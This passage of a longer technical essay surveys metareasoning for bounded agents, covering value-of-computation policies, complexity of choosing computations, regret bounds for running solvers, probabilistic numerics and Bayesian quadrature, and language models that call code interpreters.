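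A single decision can take much longer than average. Suppose one option is worth 1/2 and the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the second option shows one success or failure and reduces the agent's final payoff by 0.005. The best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But the first two simulations give different results with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently by mistake.) Whenever successes and failures are equal, the agent has the same beliefs as at the start, so it should continue no matter how many simulations it has already run. In about 0.15% of cases it runs at least 18 simulations, which reduce its payoff by at least 0.09 in total, although knowing the true success rate from the start would have been worth only 0.083.

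In other problems, the optimal policy never runs more than a fixed number of simulations. Suppose the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation subtracts c from the agent's utility. The optimal policy then runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001.

### Why this is not a bandit problem

Programs that play games such as Go often choose which simulations to run with methods designed for bandit problems. One of these, UCT, treats the possible moves in a position as the arms of a bandit. But in a bandit problem, the agent receives the reward of every arm it tries, so it has a reason to avoid arms that look bad. Simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore explore unpromising moves too little, and they have no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move.

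The two problems also differ in structure. In a standard bandit problem with independent arms and discounted rewards, the agent can give each arm a score that depends on that arm alone, and always pull the arm with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that such scores may not exist for computations, because the value of running a program depends on what else the agent could do. In their example, X is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and Y is worth 1.75 or 0.25, each with equal probability, and finding out either value takes 0.2 off the agent's total. If a third option is worth 0, the agent should examine X first, because its expected total is then 1.05, compared with 1.01 if it starts with Y. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should examine Y first, for an expected total of 1.20 rather than 1.14.

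Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule as a compromise between looking one step ahead and solving the full problem. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. In the exclusive-or example, this rule would run both programs. In tests on problems with 25 options of unknown success rate, it had a smaller loss than all the other methods, including a penalty for each simulation. The one-step rule stopped improving as this penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. The bandit method UCB1 did worse than the blinkered rule even with a good stopping rule.

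They also modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against its original UCT version on a 9 × 9 board. The modified program used an estimate of the value of information to choose which of its next moves to simulate, and UCT for the moves after that. When no simulation seemed worth more than a small threshold, it moved and saved the remaining simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64% of games. The advantage was smaller with far fewer simulations per turn, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with far more, because an extra simulation later in the game helped little.

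### Choosing computations is itself a computation

All these methods take time to calculate which program to run, and this time also counts against the agent. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises this as an objection to metareasoning as a theory of bounded agents. An agent can subtract a penalty for computation from the utility of each policy, but it must then search for the best policy by this new measure. That search also takes computation, which the agent would have to penalize at a further level, and so on without end.

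The extra levels can be hard problems in their own right. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) study three of them:

- **Dividing time between problems.** A newspaper has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. In their example, it can save 2.5 with five hours of computing by working on the first two cities, but with six hours it should spend them all on the third and save 4. The general problem is NP-complete even if the agent knows exactly how much each hour would achieve. It becomes easy if every extra hour on a problem helps less than the one before.
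- **Deciding which options to evaluate.** This is NP-hard even if each option allows only one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.
- **Choosing tests to identify the state of the world.** This is NP-hard even if the state determines the result of each test, and PSPACE-hard in general.

For the third problem, they imagine a robot at the edge of a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. The robot gains 2 if it identifies a staircase and 1 if it identifies a hole, and otherwise must walk away with nothing. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a "yes" would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for it to land, then use the result to choose the second test. Its expected gain is then 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with any other test. Dropping something can never identify the gap by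 itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would give that test no value.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) considers an agent that has one planning algorithm and decides at each step whether to let it run longer or to act on its current plan. Lin and colleagues prove that making these decisions optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. But an agent that followed their proof would first run the planner to the end, and so would solve the original problem before deciding whether to work on it. It would also have to know in advance how the planner's state will change. Because metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than planning, the agent must also divide its time between the two, which is another metareasoning problem.

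Conitzer and Sandholm's results rule out an efficient method that is optimal in every case (unless P = NP), but leave room for approximate methods and for special cases. Conitzer and Sandholm say the results are not an argument against metareasoning.

### Stopping the regress

The regress ends if the agent follows a fixed rule that takes little computation and does not deliberate about whether to follow it. Lin and colleagues designed such a rule. The agent assumes that it will think for at most one more round, and predicts the benefit of that round from how much the previous one changed the planner's estimates. Applying the rule takes time proportional to the number of actions.

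Lin and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had to cross a windy 100 × 100 grid. In one version, following the agent's initial plan led to an average total penalty of about 1,089, while the best possible plan led to 104, before any penalty for thinking. The rule did better than every fixed schedule of thinking they tried, at every penalty they set for thinking and acting. It did badly on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from the goal while it thought. There, thinking for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was nearly optimal, but the rule sometimes made the agent think again in each unfamiliar place it drifted into. They also tried looking several rounds ahead, which performed poorly because the prediction errors accumulated. Looking only one round ahead can therefore work better in practice, even though it is wrong in principle.

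Time spent on metareasoning is no longer available for solving the problem. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) ask how to divide time optimally between the two.

Another reply is to do the metareasoning before the agent has to act. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a metalevel policy as a function from beliefs to computations. A designer can use a learning algorithm to find such a policy, much as developers now train language models to limit their use of tools. The agent then only has to apply the policy, and the computation used for training is spread over many decisions.

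*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) rejects perfect rationality as a standard because no agent can meet it. The paper uses bounded optimality instead, a standard that applies to the agent's whole program, including the time it spends choosing computations. The agent therefore faces no further choice about how to choose them.

An agent can also store answers before it needs them. The doctoral thesis *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) studies this for games such as chess. Before a match, a player can consult a slower, stronger program and memorise its moves, but each memorised position subtracts λ from the player's payoff. Winning is worth 1, so a position that will arise with probability below λ is never worth memorising. In a game of at most L moves, this leaves at most (L + 1)/λ positions to consider. Orton uses this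 limit to construct a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal set to memorise against a known opponent.

He tested the algorithm with the chess program Stockfish. The player had 10 milliseconds per move and could memorise moves that Stockfish had found in 50 milliseconds. Memorising moves helped a lot against a predictable opponent and less against one that varied its moves. In the guessing game, if the number came from the same ten of the trillion on half of all mornings, the agent could run P1 on those ten in ten minutes and raise its average earnings from $5 to $7.50 a day.

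### A regret bound for running several programs

Orton also explains why general theories of optimal computation are hard to find. A theory that specified the best program for every task under limited resources would have to specify the best one for factoring large integers, and nobody knows how fast such a program can be. It is easier to prove a guarantee that compares the agent only with a given list of programs.

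*Trading Off Resource Budgets for Improved Regret Bounds* (Orton and Falck, 2022) proves a guarantee of this kind, which is also in Orton's thesis. The agent has N solvers and faces T problems in turn. It can run B of the solvers on each problem and keeps the best result. Each solver's loss on a problem lies between 0 and 1, for example 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the one solver that did best over all T problems.

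The agent must choose at random to some extent. If its choices were predictable, an adversary could pick problems on which exactly the chosen solvers fail, and the regret would be at least (1 − B/N)T. Orton and Falck's algorithm therefore keeps a running total of each solver's costs, subtracts a random amount from each total, and runs the B solvers with the lowest results. The agent falls further behind only when a solver outside this group overtakes all B of them at once. With random amounts of average size 1/ε, the probability of this in any one round is at most ε^B. The expected regret is therefore at most

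ε^B · T + (1 + ln N)/ε

where the second term is the price of the randomness. With the best balance between the two terms, the bound becomes 2T^(1/(B+1)) · (1 + ln N)^(B/(B+1)). For a million problems and 100 solvers, this gives:

| Solvers run per problem | Bound on total regret |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 230 |
| 14 | 25 |

Orton reports that Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) later achieved regret proportional to ln N with only two solvers per problem, however many problems there are. For any fixed B, this matches his lower bound up to a constant.

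These bounds assume that the agent learns after each problem how every solver would have done. As Orton points out, it could learn this only by running them all, which the budget is meant to avoid. He and Falck therefore prove a second bound for an agent that sees only the results of the solvers it ran. This agent needs unbiased estimates of the other solvers' costs, and if these estimates can be as large as K, the regret grows as T^(1/(B+1)) · (K ln N)^(B/(B+1)). The simplest way to get the estimates is to run one extra solver, chosen at random, each time, which makes K equal to N. With 100 solvers and B = 2, this multiplies the bound by about 22.

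This is a proved regret bound for an agent that chooses which programs to run, but it guarantees much less than Kosoy's proposal requires. The agent always uses its full budget, and the computation spent running programs doesn't count towards its regret. It can't use one output to decide what to run next on the same problem. It also learns about each solver separately, so it would not discover a pattern such as M. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for P2 would add little to the bound, since ln N would be only 693, but the agent would have to keep a running total for each one.

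In the last part of his thesis, Orton considers an agent that collects useful code. For each batch of problems, it tries every program up to a fixed length, together with every short piece of code that the programs might share. It favours programs that are short and perform well, and stores the shared code. Later programs can refer to that code instead of containing it, so solutions that were once too long become short enough to find. The stored code resembles the templates that made fast equivalents easier to find in the example of recursive metalearning.

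Orton proves that the agent's probability of finding a solution approaches 1 if there is a program that is short enough given the current stock and that the evidence increasingly favours. The order of search is fixed, so the agent spends no time deciding what to run. But it has to try every combination of program and shared code, which takes about 10¹⁸ runs for each problem if programs are 40 bits long and shared code is 20 bits long.

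## What does probabilistic numerics prove about computation as inference?

To judge whether a program is worth running, an agent needs probabilities for what the program might return. Probabilistic numerics provides these for numerical problems, such as estimating an integral or solving a large system of equations. It treats a numerical method as a learner that starts with a prior over the unknown quantity, uses function evaluations as observations, and returns a probability distribution instead of a single number. The integral of a known function is fixed, so this distribution expresses computational uncertainty. The field has theorems about how accurate its answers are, while metacognitive agents still lack a regret bound.

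*Fast Automatic Bayesian Cubature Using Matching Kernels and Designs* (2022) traces the idea back to Henri Poincaré. In 1988 the statistician Persi Diaconis drew attention to it by deriving a textbook method of integration, the trapezoid rule, from a prior over functions. Another statistician, Anthony O'Hagan, popularised the name Bayesian quadrature in 1991 ("quadrature" is an old word for numerical integration). Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Hans Kersting extended the approach to other kinds of computation in their 2022 textbook *Probabilistic Numerics: Computation as Machine Learning*.

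### Integrating a function from a few values

Suppose we want the integral of a function f from 0 to 1, and we know that f(0) = 0. Our prior for f is Brownian motion, a random continuous path that starts at 0. Its change over any interval of length h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance h, and is independent of its changes elsewhere. Under this prior, the integral has mean 0 and variance 1/3 before we evaluate f.

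Now evaluate f at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Between two neighbouring points, the expected path is the straight line that joins them. The posterior mean of the integral is therefore the area under these lines, which is the trapezoid rule. The path's random deviation from the line over a gap of length h adds h³/12 to the variance of the integral. With n gaps of length 1/n, the total variance is

n × (1/n)³/12 = 1/(12n²)

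For n = 10, the variance is 1/1,200, so the standard deviation is about 0.029. If f(x) = x², the rule gives 0.335. The true integral is 1/3, so the error is about 0.0017, well within one standard deviation.

Brownian motion is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points. *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey by Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), shows that other kernels lead to other classical rules. For example, a kernel that allows only polynomials of low degree leads to rules that integrate those polynomials exactly.

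The posterior variance under such a kernel is zero, whatever the function. For example, if the prior allows only straight lines, the values of x² at 0 and 1 give an estimate of 1/2 for its integral over [0, 1], with complete certainty, though the true value is 1/3. The estimate is wrong because the prior excludes x², so the problem is not realizable, and it is certain because two values determine a line.

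### The same number as a worst-case guarantee

The standard deviation of 0.029 also has a meaning that does not involve probability. Every kernel determines a norm, a number that measures how large and rough a function is. For Brownian motion, the square of the norm is

‖f‖² = ∫₀¹ f′(x)² dx

The trapezoid rule's largest possible error on functions with f(0) = 0 and a norm of at most 1 equals the posterior standard deviation. The worst function is zero at all eleven points and rises in a parabolic arch, about 0.043 high, between each pair of neighbours. The rule returns 0 for this function, but the area under the ten arches is 0.029.

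The error is at most the function's norm, ‖f‖, times the posterior standard deviation. The norm of x² is about 1.15, which gives a limit of 0.033, and the actual error is a twentieth of that.

Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that this equality holds for Gaussian-process priors in general. Bayesian quadrature also has the smallest worst-case error of any weighted sum of the same evaluations. So an agent that averages over a Gaussian prior and an agent that prepares for the worst function in the ball (functions with norm at most 1) will give the same estimate if both use weighted sums of those evaluations. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) contains a similar theorem for predictions of the function's value at a single point.

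To turn this into a limit on the actual error, the user must know a finite upper bound on the function's norm. Assuming that the prior is correct doesn't provide one, because for most kernels in common use, a function drawn from the prior has an infinite norm with probability one. A Brownian path, for example, is so jagged that its norm is infinite. So although the Bayesian and worst-case readings give the same number, they apply to different functions.

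### When the prior is wrong

Mahsereci and Karvonen think some mismatch between the prior and the function is inevitable in anything beyond toy examples. They report how fast the error shrinks for the Matérn family of kernels, where the user chooses how smooth the functions are. Suppose the prior assumes smoothness α, which is roughly a number of derivatives, and the function has smoothness β. The N evaluations are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions. If β is greater than d/2 and no greater than α, the error is at most on the order of

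N^(−β/d)

No method has a better worst-case rate for functions of smoothness β, so assuming too much smoothness does not make the rate worse. If the function is smoother than the prior assumes, the general guarantee is only N^(−α/d), although the error can shrink faster under further conditions.

In one dimension with β = 1, ten times as many evaluations divide the guaranteed error by 10. In ten dimensions with β = 6, they divide it by only about 4, slightly better than the factor of 3.2 from averaging random samples.

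The error bars are less robust than the estimates. Suppose the prior assumes smoothness α = 3 but the function has smoothness β = 1. With a fixed prior, the posterior standard deviation shrinks on the order of N^(−3), because it equals the worst-case error for the smoother functions. A hundred times as many evaluations then reduce the standard deviation by a factor of a million, while the actual error may fall only by a factor of a hundred. The estimate still converges at the best possible rate, but the error bars become far too narrow.

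The scale of the prior matters too. Under a fixed prior, the posterior variance depends on where we evaluated the function and not on the values we found. It is therefore the same for 100x² as for x², although the error is a hundred times as large. The usual remedy is to fit the scale to the data. For Brownian motion, the fitted scale σ² is the average over the gaps of (change in f)²/(length of the gap). With ten evaluations this gives:

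| Function | Actual error | Standard deviation, fixed prior | Standard deviation, fitted scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² | 0.0017 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 100x² | 0.17 | 0.029 | 1.05 |

Fitting the scale corrects the overconfidence about 100x², but the method is then underconfident about both functions. Its standard deviation is about six times the actual error after ten evaluations and 63 times after a thousand, because x² is much smoother than a Brownian path.

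A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. As with a digit of π, we cannot judge this from one integral and need a family of similar problems. A method may be calibrated on one family and badly miscalibrated on another.

### Limited data and limited computation

Gaussian processes can also make predictions from noisy measurements. Computing the exact posterior from n measurements requires solving n equations in n unknowns, and the work grows as n³. For 1.8 million measurements, this is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior and usually treat the approximation as exact.

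In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues include the approximation error in the posterior uncertainty. They write, "Finite compute is as true a source of posterior uncertainty as finite data."

Their algorithm starts with a Gaussian prior over the solution to the n equations. At each step it chooses a weighted combination of the measurements, called an action, calculates one number from it, and uses that number to update the distribution over the solution. The variance of a prediction is the sum of two parts. *Mathematical uncertainty* is the variance that the exact posterior would have, and comes from limited data. *Computational uncertainty* is the variance added by not finishing the calculation. Calculating either part would take too long, but the algorithm can calculate their sum directly.

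For example, suppose a room's temperature differs from 20°C by an unknown amount with prior mean 0 and variance 1. Two thermometers, each with an independent error of variance 1, read 1.5 and 0.3 degrees above 20. The exact posterior has mean (1.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6 and variance 1/3.

If the first action uses only the first reading, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 1/2, of which 1/3 is mathematical and 1/6 is computational. A second step would remove the computational part. If the first action had instead added the two readings, one step would have given the exact answer, because the posterior depends only on their sum.

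Wenger and colleagues prove that the two kinds of uncertainty have worst-case meanings like the one for integrals. Over all functions with norm at most 1, under a norm that also accounts for noise, the largest possible gap between the approximate prediction and the truth at any new point is the square root of the sum of the combined variance and the noise variance. Over the same functions, the largest gap between the approximate and exact predictions is the square root of the computational variance.

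They also prove that the algorithm reaches the exact predictions in at most n steps if no action is redundant. How much it achieves in fewer steps depends on the actions. One good choice reproduces the method of conjugate gradients, a standard way to solve large systems of equations. The relative error in the solution after i steps is then at most

2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^i

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the system. If κ is 100, thirty steps bring the error below 0.5%. If κ is 10,000, this takes about 300 steps.

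The computation grows as n²i for n measurements and i steps, so with 50,000 measurements and 500 steps it is about a hundredth of n³. In tests on datasets with about 5,000 to 57,000 measurements, the version based on conjugate gradients predicted as well as an existing program while using half the computation. Another version had lower errors than SVGP, a widely used approximation, when both summarised the data with the same set of points, but SVGP takes much less time per summary point.

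Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, made the method faster by giving each action its own small block of measurements. On parallel hardware, the running time then grows only in proportion to n. They also let the algorithm learn the actions while it fits the kernel. They used 512 actions and compared the result with SVGP, which had 1,024 summary points:

| Dataset | Measurements | Error, SVGP | Error, computation-aware | Time, SVGP | Time, computation-aware |
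| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein | 41,157 | 0.564 | 0.545 | 17 min | 14 min |
| Road | 391,387 | 0.277 | 0.159 | 2 h 8 min | 2 h 12 min |
| Power | 1,844,352 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 5 h 8 min | 4 h 33 min |

Errors are root mean squared errors on held-out test data. On the largest dataset, the two methods predicted about equally well, but the computation-aware method's 95% intervals came closer to containing 95% of the test data. An older approximation did better on a bike-rental dataset of 15,642 measurements, but it could not handle the largest datasets.

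For a fixed kernel, the computation-aware variance is never smaller than the exact posterior variance. The approximation therefore can't cause overconfidence, though a bad kernel can still make both the computation-aware and exact posteriors overconfident.

Wenger and colleagues also show that, when the actions are fixed in advance, the computation-aware posterior is exactly what a Bayesian would believe after seeing only the numbers that the actions calculate. In the thermometer example, the computer has both readings in memory, but after one step it makes the same predictions as somebody who has read only the first thermometer. The theory thus treats unprocessed data as unseen. This makes the uncertainty easy to interpret, but it works only for computations that process data in this way, so it doesn't help with a digit of π, for which there are no data to process.

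### Are these methods Bayesian?

*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) observes that the field had lacked clear statistical principles and defines which methods count as Bayesian. Roughly, a method's output must be the true posterior, given its prior and the information it has collected. Bayesian quadrature meets this condition if its calculations are exact. Many other methods do not, because they only approximate the posterior.

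The conjugate gradient method chooses each action based on the errors that remain, so the actions depend on the measurements, but the update treats the actions as if they had been fixed in advance. It therefore does not account for what the choice of actions reveals about the data, and its probabilities may not be calibrated.

The worst-case bound holds for every function and every set of actions, so it still holds when the function influences the actions. Calibration needs a separate argument. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves that the predictions are calibrated if the equation solver is calibrated and its stated covariance does not depend on the measured values. The remaining task is to find a solver that is both calibrated and fast.

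### The price of the error bar

Bayesian quadrature with N evaluations normally requires solving N equations, and doubling N makes solving them take eight times as long. With 100,000 evaluations, storing the matrix of these equations would alone take about 80 gigabytes. Averaging random samples requires neither the equations nor the matrix. Mahsereci and Karvonen conclude that, apart from special cases, Bayesian quadrature is not a serious competitor to random sampling when a problem needs very many evaluations. One special case matches the kernel to a regular pattern of points, which reduces the work to order N log N.

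The overhead hardly matters if each evaluation is slow. If f is a simulation that takes an hour, a hundred evaluations take more than four days, while solving a hundred equations takes well under a second. A good prior is also most useful in this case, because there are few evaluations to learn from.

Bayesian quadrature also needs the integral of the kernel. If that integral has no exact formula, the user must estimate it numerically, which is the kind of problem the method was meant to solve. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) quotes O'Hagan's warning about "degenerating into infinite regress" and describes his remedy of choosing a prior whose integrals are easy. The regress of metareasoning ends in a similar way, with a rule simple enough to use without deliberation. But O'Hagan's remedy restricts the choice of priors and problems. Most applications integrate over a uniform or Gaussian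 distribution in a few dimensions.

### Does it help to choose evaluations along the way?

A theorem limits what an agent can gain in integration by using each output to decide what to run next. Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1971 that choosing points adaptively does not reduce the worst-case error of estimating a linear quantity, such as an integral, if the class of possible functions is convex and symmetric. Symmetric means that if f is in the class, so is −f.

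To prove this, suppose every evaluation returns 0, which fixes the list of points an adaptive method will choose. Take the function in the class that is zero at all those points and has the largest integral, such as the row of arches. That function and its negative produce the same evaluations, so the method must give the same answer for both, and it is wrong about at least one of them by at least the size of its integral. A method that chooses the same points in advance can guarantee an error no larger than this. If the goal is to approximate the whole function instead of its integral, later theorems show that adaptive choice can reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of two.

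Bayesian quadrature with a fixed Gaussian prior has the same feature. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so the user can work out the best points before evaluating anything. Looking only one step ahead can leave a larger variance than planning all the points together. Mahsereci and Karvonen give an example with Brownian motion and two evaluations. The best pair of points is 2/5 and 4/5, which leaves a variance of 1/75. A method that chooses each point as if it were the last picks 2/3 and then 1/3, which leaves a variance of 1/54.

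These results are similar to the finding that adaptive queries save a planner at most a logarithmic factor on the hardest tables, but they depend on the question being linear and the class being symmetric. Suppose we want to find a zero of a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1. If we choose 20 evaluation points in advance, we can only guarantee narrowing the location to an interval of length 1/21. If we instead evaluate the midpoint, keep the half where the sign changes and repeat, 20 evaluations narrow the interval to less than a millionth.

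Adaptive choice can also help with integrals when the method learns about its prior during the run. If early evaluations show that the function is smooth on the left and rough on the right, it makes sense to place more of the remaining evaluations on the right. *A Locally Adaptive Bayesian Cubature Method* (2019) takes this approach. Other methods use the fact that a function is never negative, which makes the class of possible functions asymmetric. They model the function as the square of a Gaussian process, so their uncertainty depends on the values they find, and using those values to choose the next point can help. The posterior then usually has no exact formula, so these methods approximate it.

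The theorem is therefore a weak objection to metacognitive agents. Learning which automaton matches a program is much more like searching for a zero crossing than like integration, because the agent is trying to identify a rule rather than estimate an average.

### From integrals to programs and decisions

The larger obstacle is that these theorems assume a function's values at nearby inputs are related. If f is smooth, its value at 0.5 gives a lot of information about its value at 0.51. A program's outputs need not be related in this way. In the guessing game, P1's bit for 41,507 may give no information about its bit for 41,508. Someone could define a kernel over programs, but it would be useful only if programs it rated as similar had similar outputs, and it is unclear how an agent would find such a kernel.

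Bayesian quadrature also treats the function it integrates as a black box. Anyone who knows some calculus can integrate x² exactly from its formula, but the method does not use the formula, and a Brownian motion prior gives x² probability zero. An agent that learns about programs would need to use their code as well as their outputs, which Kosoy's credal sets over program outputs would allow. Cockayne and colleagues extend their theory to pipelines, in which the output of one numerical method becomes the input of the next. This is a step towards larger programs, though each stage still needs its own suitable prior.

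Some researchers have connected these methods to agents that act. In reinforcement learning, the methods can estimate how an agent's expected reward would change if it adjusted its policy slightly, since this quantity is an integral. In *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024), a robot with limited computing power learns a model of how it moves, and its controller accounts for the errors from cutting the computation short. The paper measures how these errors affect the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the controller can bring the robot back to its target, and tests the design on several standard control tasks. The guarantee concerns stability, not regret, and the robot doesn't decide which computations are worth running.

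Methods that do weigh costs usually aim to gain information. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe a 2020 method that chooses the evaluation that gives the most information about the integral per unit of cost. The value of computation instead depends on how much a computation improves a decision. Wenger and colleagues propose future work on choosing which computations to run, within a fixed budget, to help with a later task.

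## Do language models that call a computer behave like these agents?

Language models that write and run code choose their own computations, as Kosoy's agent would. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, called the context, to calculate a probability for each possible next token, then draws one according to those probabilities. Developers now connect these models to an interpreter, a program that runs code, so a model can request a computation and read the result.

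### Write, run, read

Suppose a language model must find the sum of the digits of 2^1000. If it guessed, its probability would be spread over hundreds of plausible totals. Instead it writes a line of Python and a marker that ends the code. The system pauses the model, runs the line and adds the output, 1366, to the context. When the model continues, it puts almost all its probability on the right answer.

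*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the loop formally. The state at each turn consists of the problem, the history so far and the contents of a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code runs. The model's next action is either text, which joins the history, or code, which goes to the sandbox and adds its printed output or an error message to the history. Variables stay in the sandbox between calls, so the model can build on earlier computations.

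In PAL (2022), Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model write its reasoning as a program and used the interpreter's output as the answer. In Toolformer (2023), Timo Schick and colleagues trained a model on its own calls to tools such as a calculator, keeping only calls whose results made the following text easier to predict.

### Learning to call from reward alone

Reinforcement learning can now teach a model when to call a computer. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They collected written solutions to maths problems, replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output, and threw out solutions with wrong answers. The model first learned to imitate these examples.

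The model then attempted problems with a working interpreter. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of whether its code ran without errors or how often it called the interpreter. Feng and colleagues excluded the interpreter's output from the training calculation because the model had not written it. This kept training stable, but also meant that this stage did not train the model to predict what a program would return.

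They tested the model on AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems a year:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.7% | not reported |
| Trained on code examples only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with an interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version with an interpreter needed 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only version. By the end of training, about 98% of its answers contained code, and its average answer had shrunk from 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model also called the interpreter earlier and often repaired its code after an error message.

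Newer models with an interpreter solve almost every problem on AIME 2025. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports 99.2% for both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-OSS-120B used code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, so models with the same score can differ a lot in how often they use code.

Code tools can make a language model's answers more accurate without improving its reasoning. *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning*, the research lab Megagon's account of a 2026 study, reports that code tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points. But in side-by-side comparisons of the reasoning, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often, because models with tools tended to rely on the tool's output instead of justifying the answer.

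### Which solutions an interpreter puts within reach

According to earlier theory, reinforcement learning on text alone can only change the probabilities of solutions the original model could already produce. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that an interpreter removes this limit. They count a solution as reachable if the model produces it with probability at least ε. For some ε and some family of problems, a model with an interpreter can reach every solution the text-only model can, and others as well.

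The proof uses a function H that assigns each input a fixed string of m random bits. If the solution requires H's value on some input, a model with access to H can call H to get it. The text-only model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^(−m), or about one in a million for m = 20.

This is a weak argument for running programs, because no amount of thinking would reveal H's value. Calling H is more like looking up a fact than computing a digit of π, which a text-only model could work out in writing if it had enough room.

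Lin and Xu's second theorem is that, for any limit on tokens, some problems are large enough that the model can carry out the algorithm only by calling the interpreter. For example, a program that doubles the number 1 a thousand times takes a few dozen tokens, while a model that wrote out every doubling would need about 150,000 digits. For 100,000 doublings, the model would need about 1.5 billion digits, but the program would hardly get longer. The limit does not include the interpreter's running time, so it does not rule out short programs that would never finish, such as one that tests all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for P2.

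Lin and Xu tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with Python and one text-only, on 512 hard maths problems, with 256 attempts per problem. The version with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the 512) that the text-only version never solved, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the text-only version did solve. A model can always answer without using its interpreter, so in principle it need not lose any problems, but training does not guarantee this.

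Python helped most on problems that a standard algorithm solves, but the version with Python was still about nine points ahead on the most abstract problems. On one problem, the model derived a candidate answer, √3, from a simple example, tested it numerically on other cases, and then worked on a proof. Kosoy's agent would learn M in a similar way, by running experiments on a mathematical question before relying on the answer.

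### Looking things up and writing things down

An external system can also save a model from having to store information. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare memorising facts with looking them up in a database. Each fact gives a person's value for some attribute, such as a birthplace. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible collection of facts. To be able to memorise any such collection, it therefore needs

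P ≥ (N/b) · Σₐ log₂|Vₐ|

where N is the number of people and |Vₐ| is the number of possible values of attribute a. In their experiments, four attributes had 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, which comes to about 31 bits per person. At two bits per parameter, an estimate from earlier experiments, a million people would take about 16 million parameters.

Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer (the usual design for language models) with at most eight layers that copies a person's name into a database query and the reply into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. They prove that this network exists, but not that training will find it. In their experiments, small models trained on up to about 1,000 facts memorised them even though they had a database. With more facts, the models learned to write queries, much as the constructed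 network does, and these also worked on databases they had never seen. Odonnat (2026), in a talk also titled *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, adds that existing models learned to query in very few training steps and kept their other abilities, whereas memorising many facts made them worse at a test of common sense.

The same calculation applies to a table of program outputs. A model that stored P1's bit for each of a trillion numbers would need 500 billion parameters, at two bits per parameter. The program takes only 10 bits to describe, so a model that can run it needs to store little.

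*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that run out of memory while they work. A transformer's memory grows with the text, and so does the work for each new token. State space models avoid this growth with a fixed-size memory. But such a model can be in only finitely many states when it starts to answer, so it can give only finitely many answers. To add any two 1,000-digit numbers, it needs about 3,300 bits of memory. The paper proves that for tasks like addition, the error of any such model approaches 100% as the problems get longer, even if it can write out its reasoning. A single tool call does not help, because the model must fit the reply into the same memory before it answers.

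The result reverses if the model can call a tool as often as it likes. The tool in the theorem is only a tape on which the model can move a pointer and read or write symbols. For any computable task of this kind, there is training data from which a simple learner can reach any chosen accuracy on problems of every greater length. The data must show each step of a suitable algorithm, so someone must already know the algorithm.

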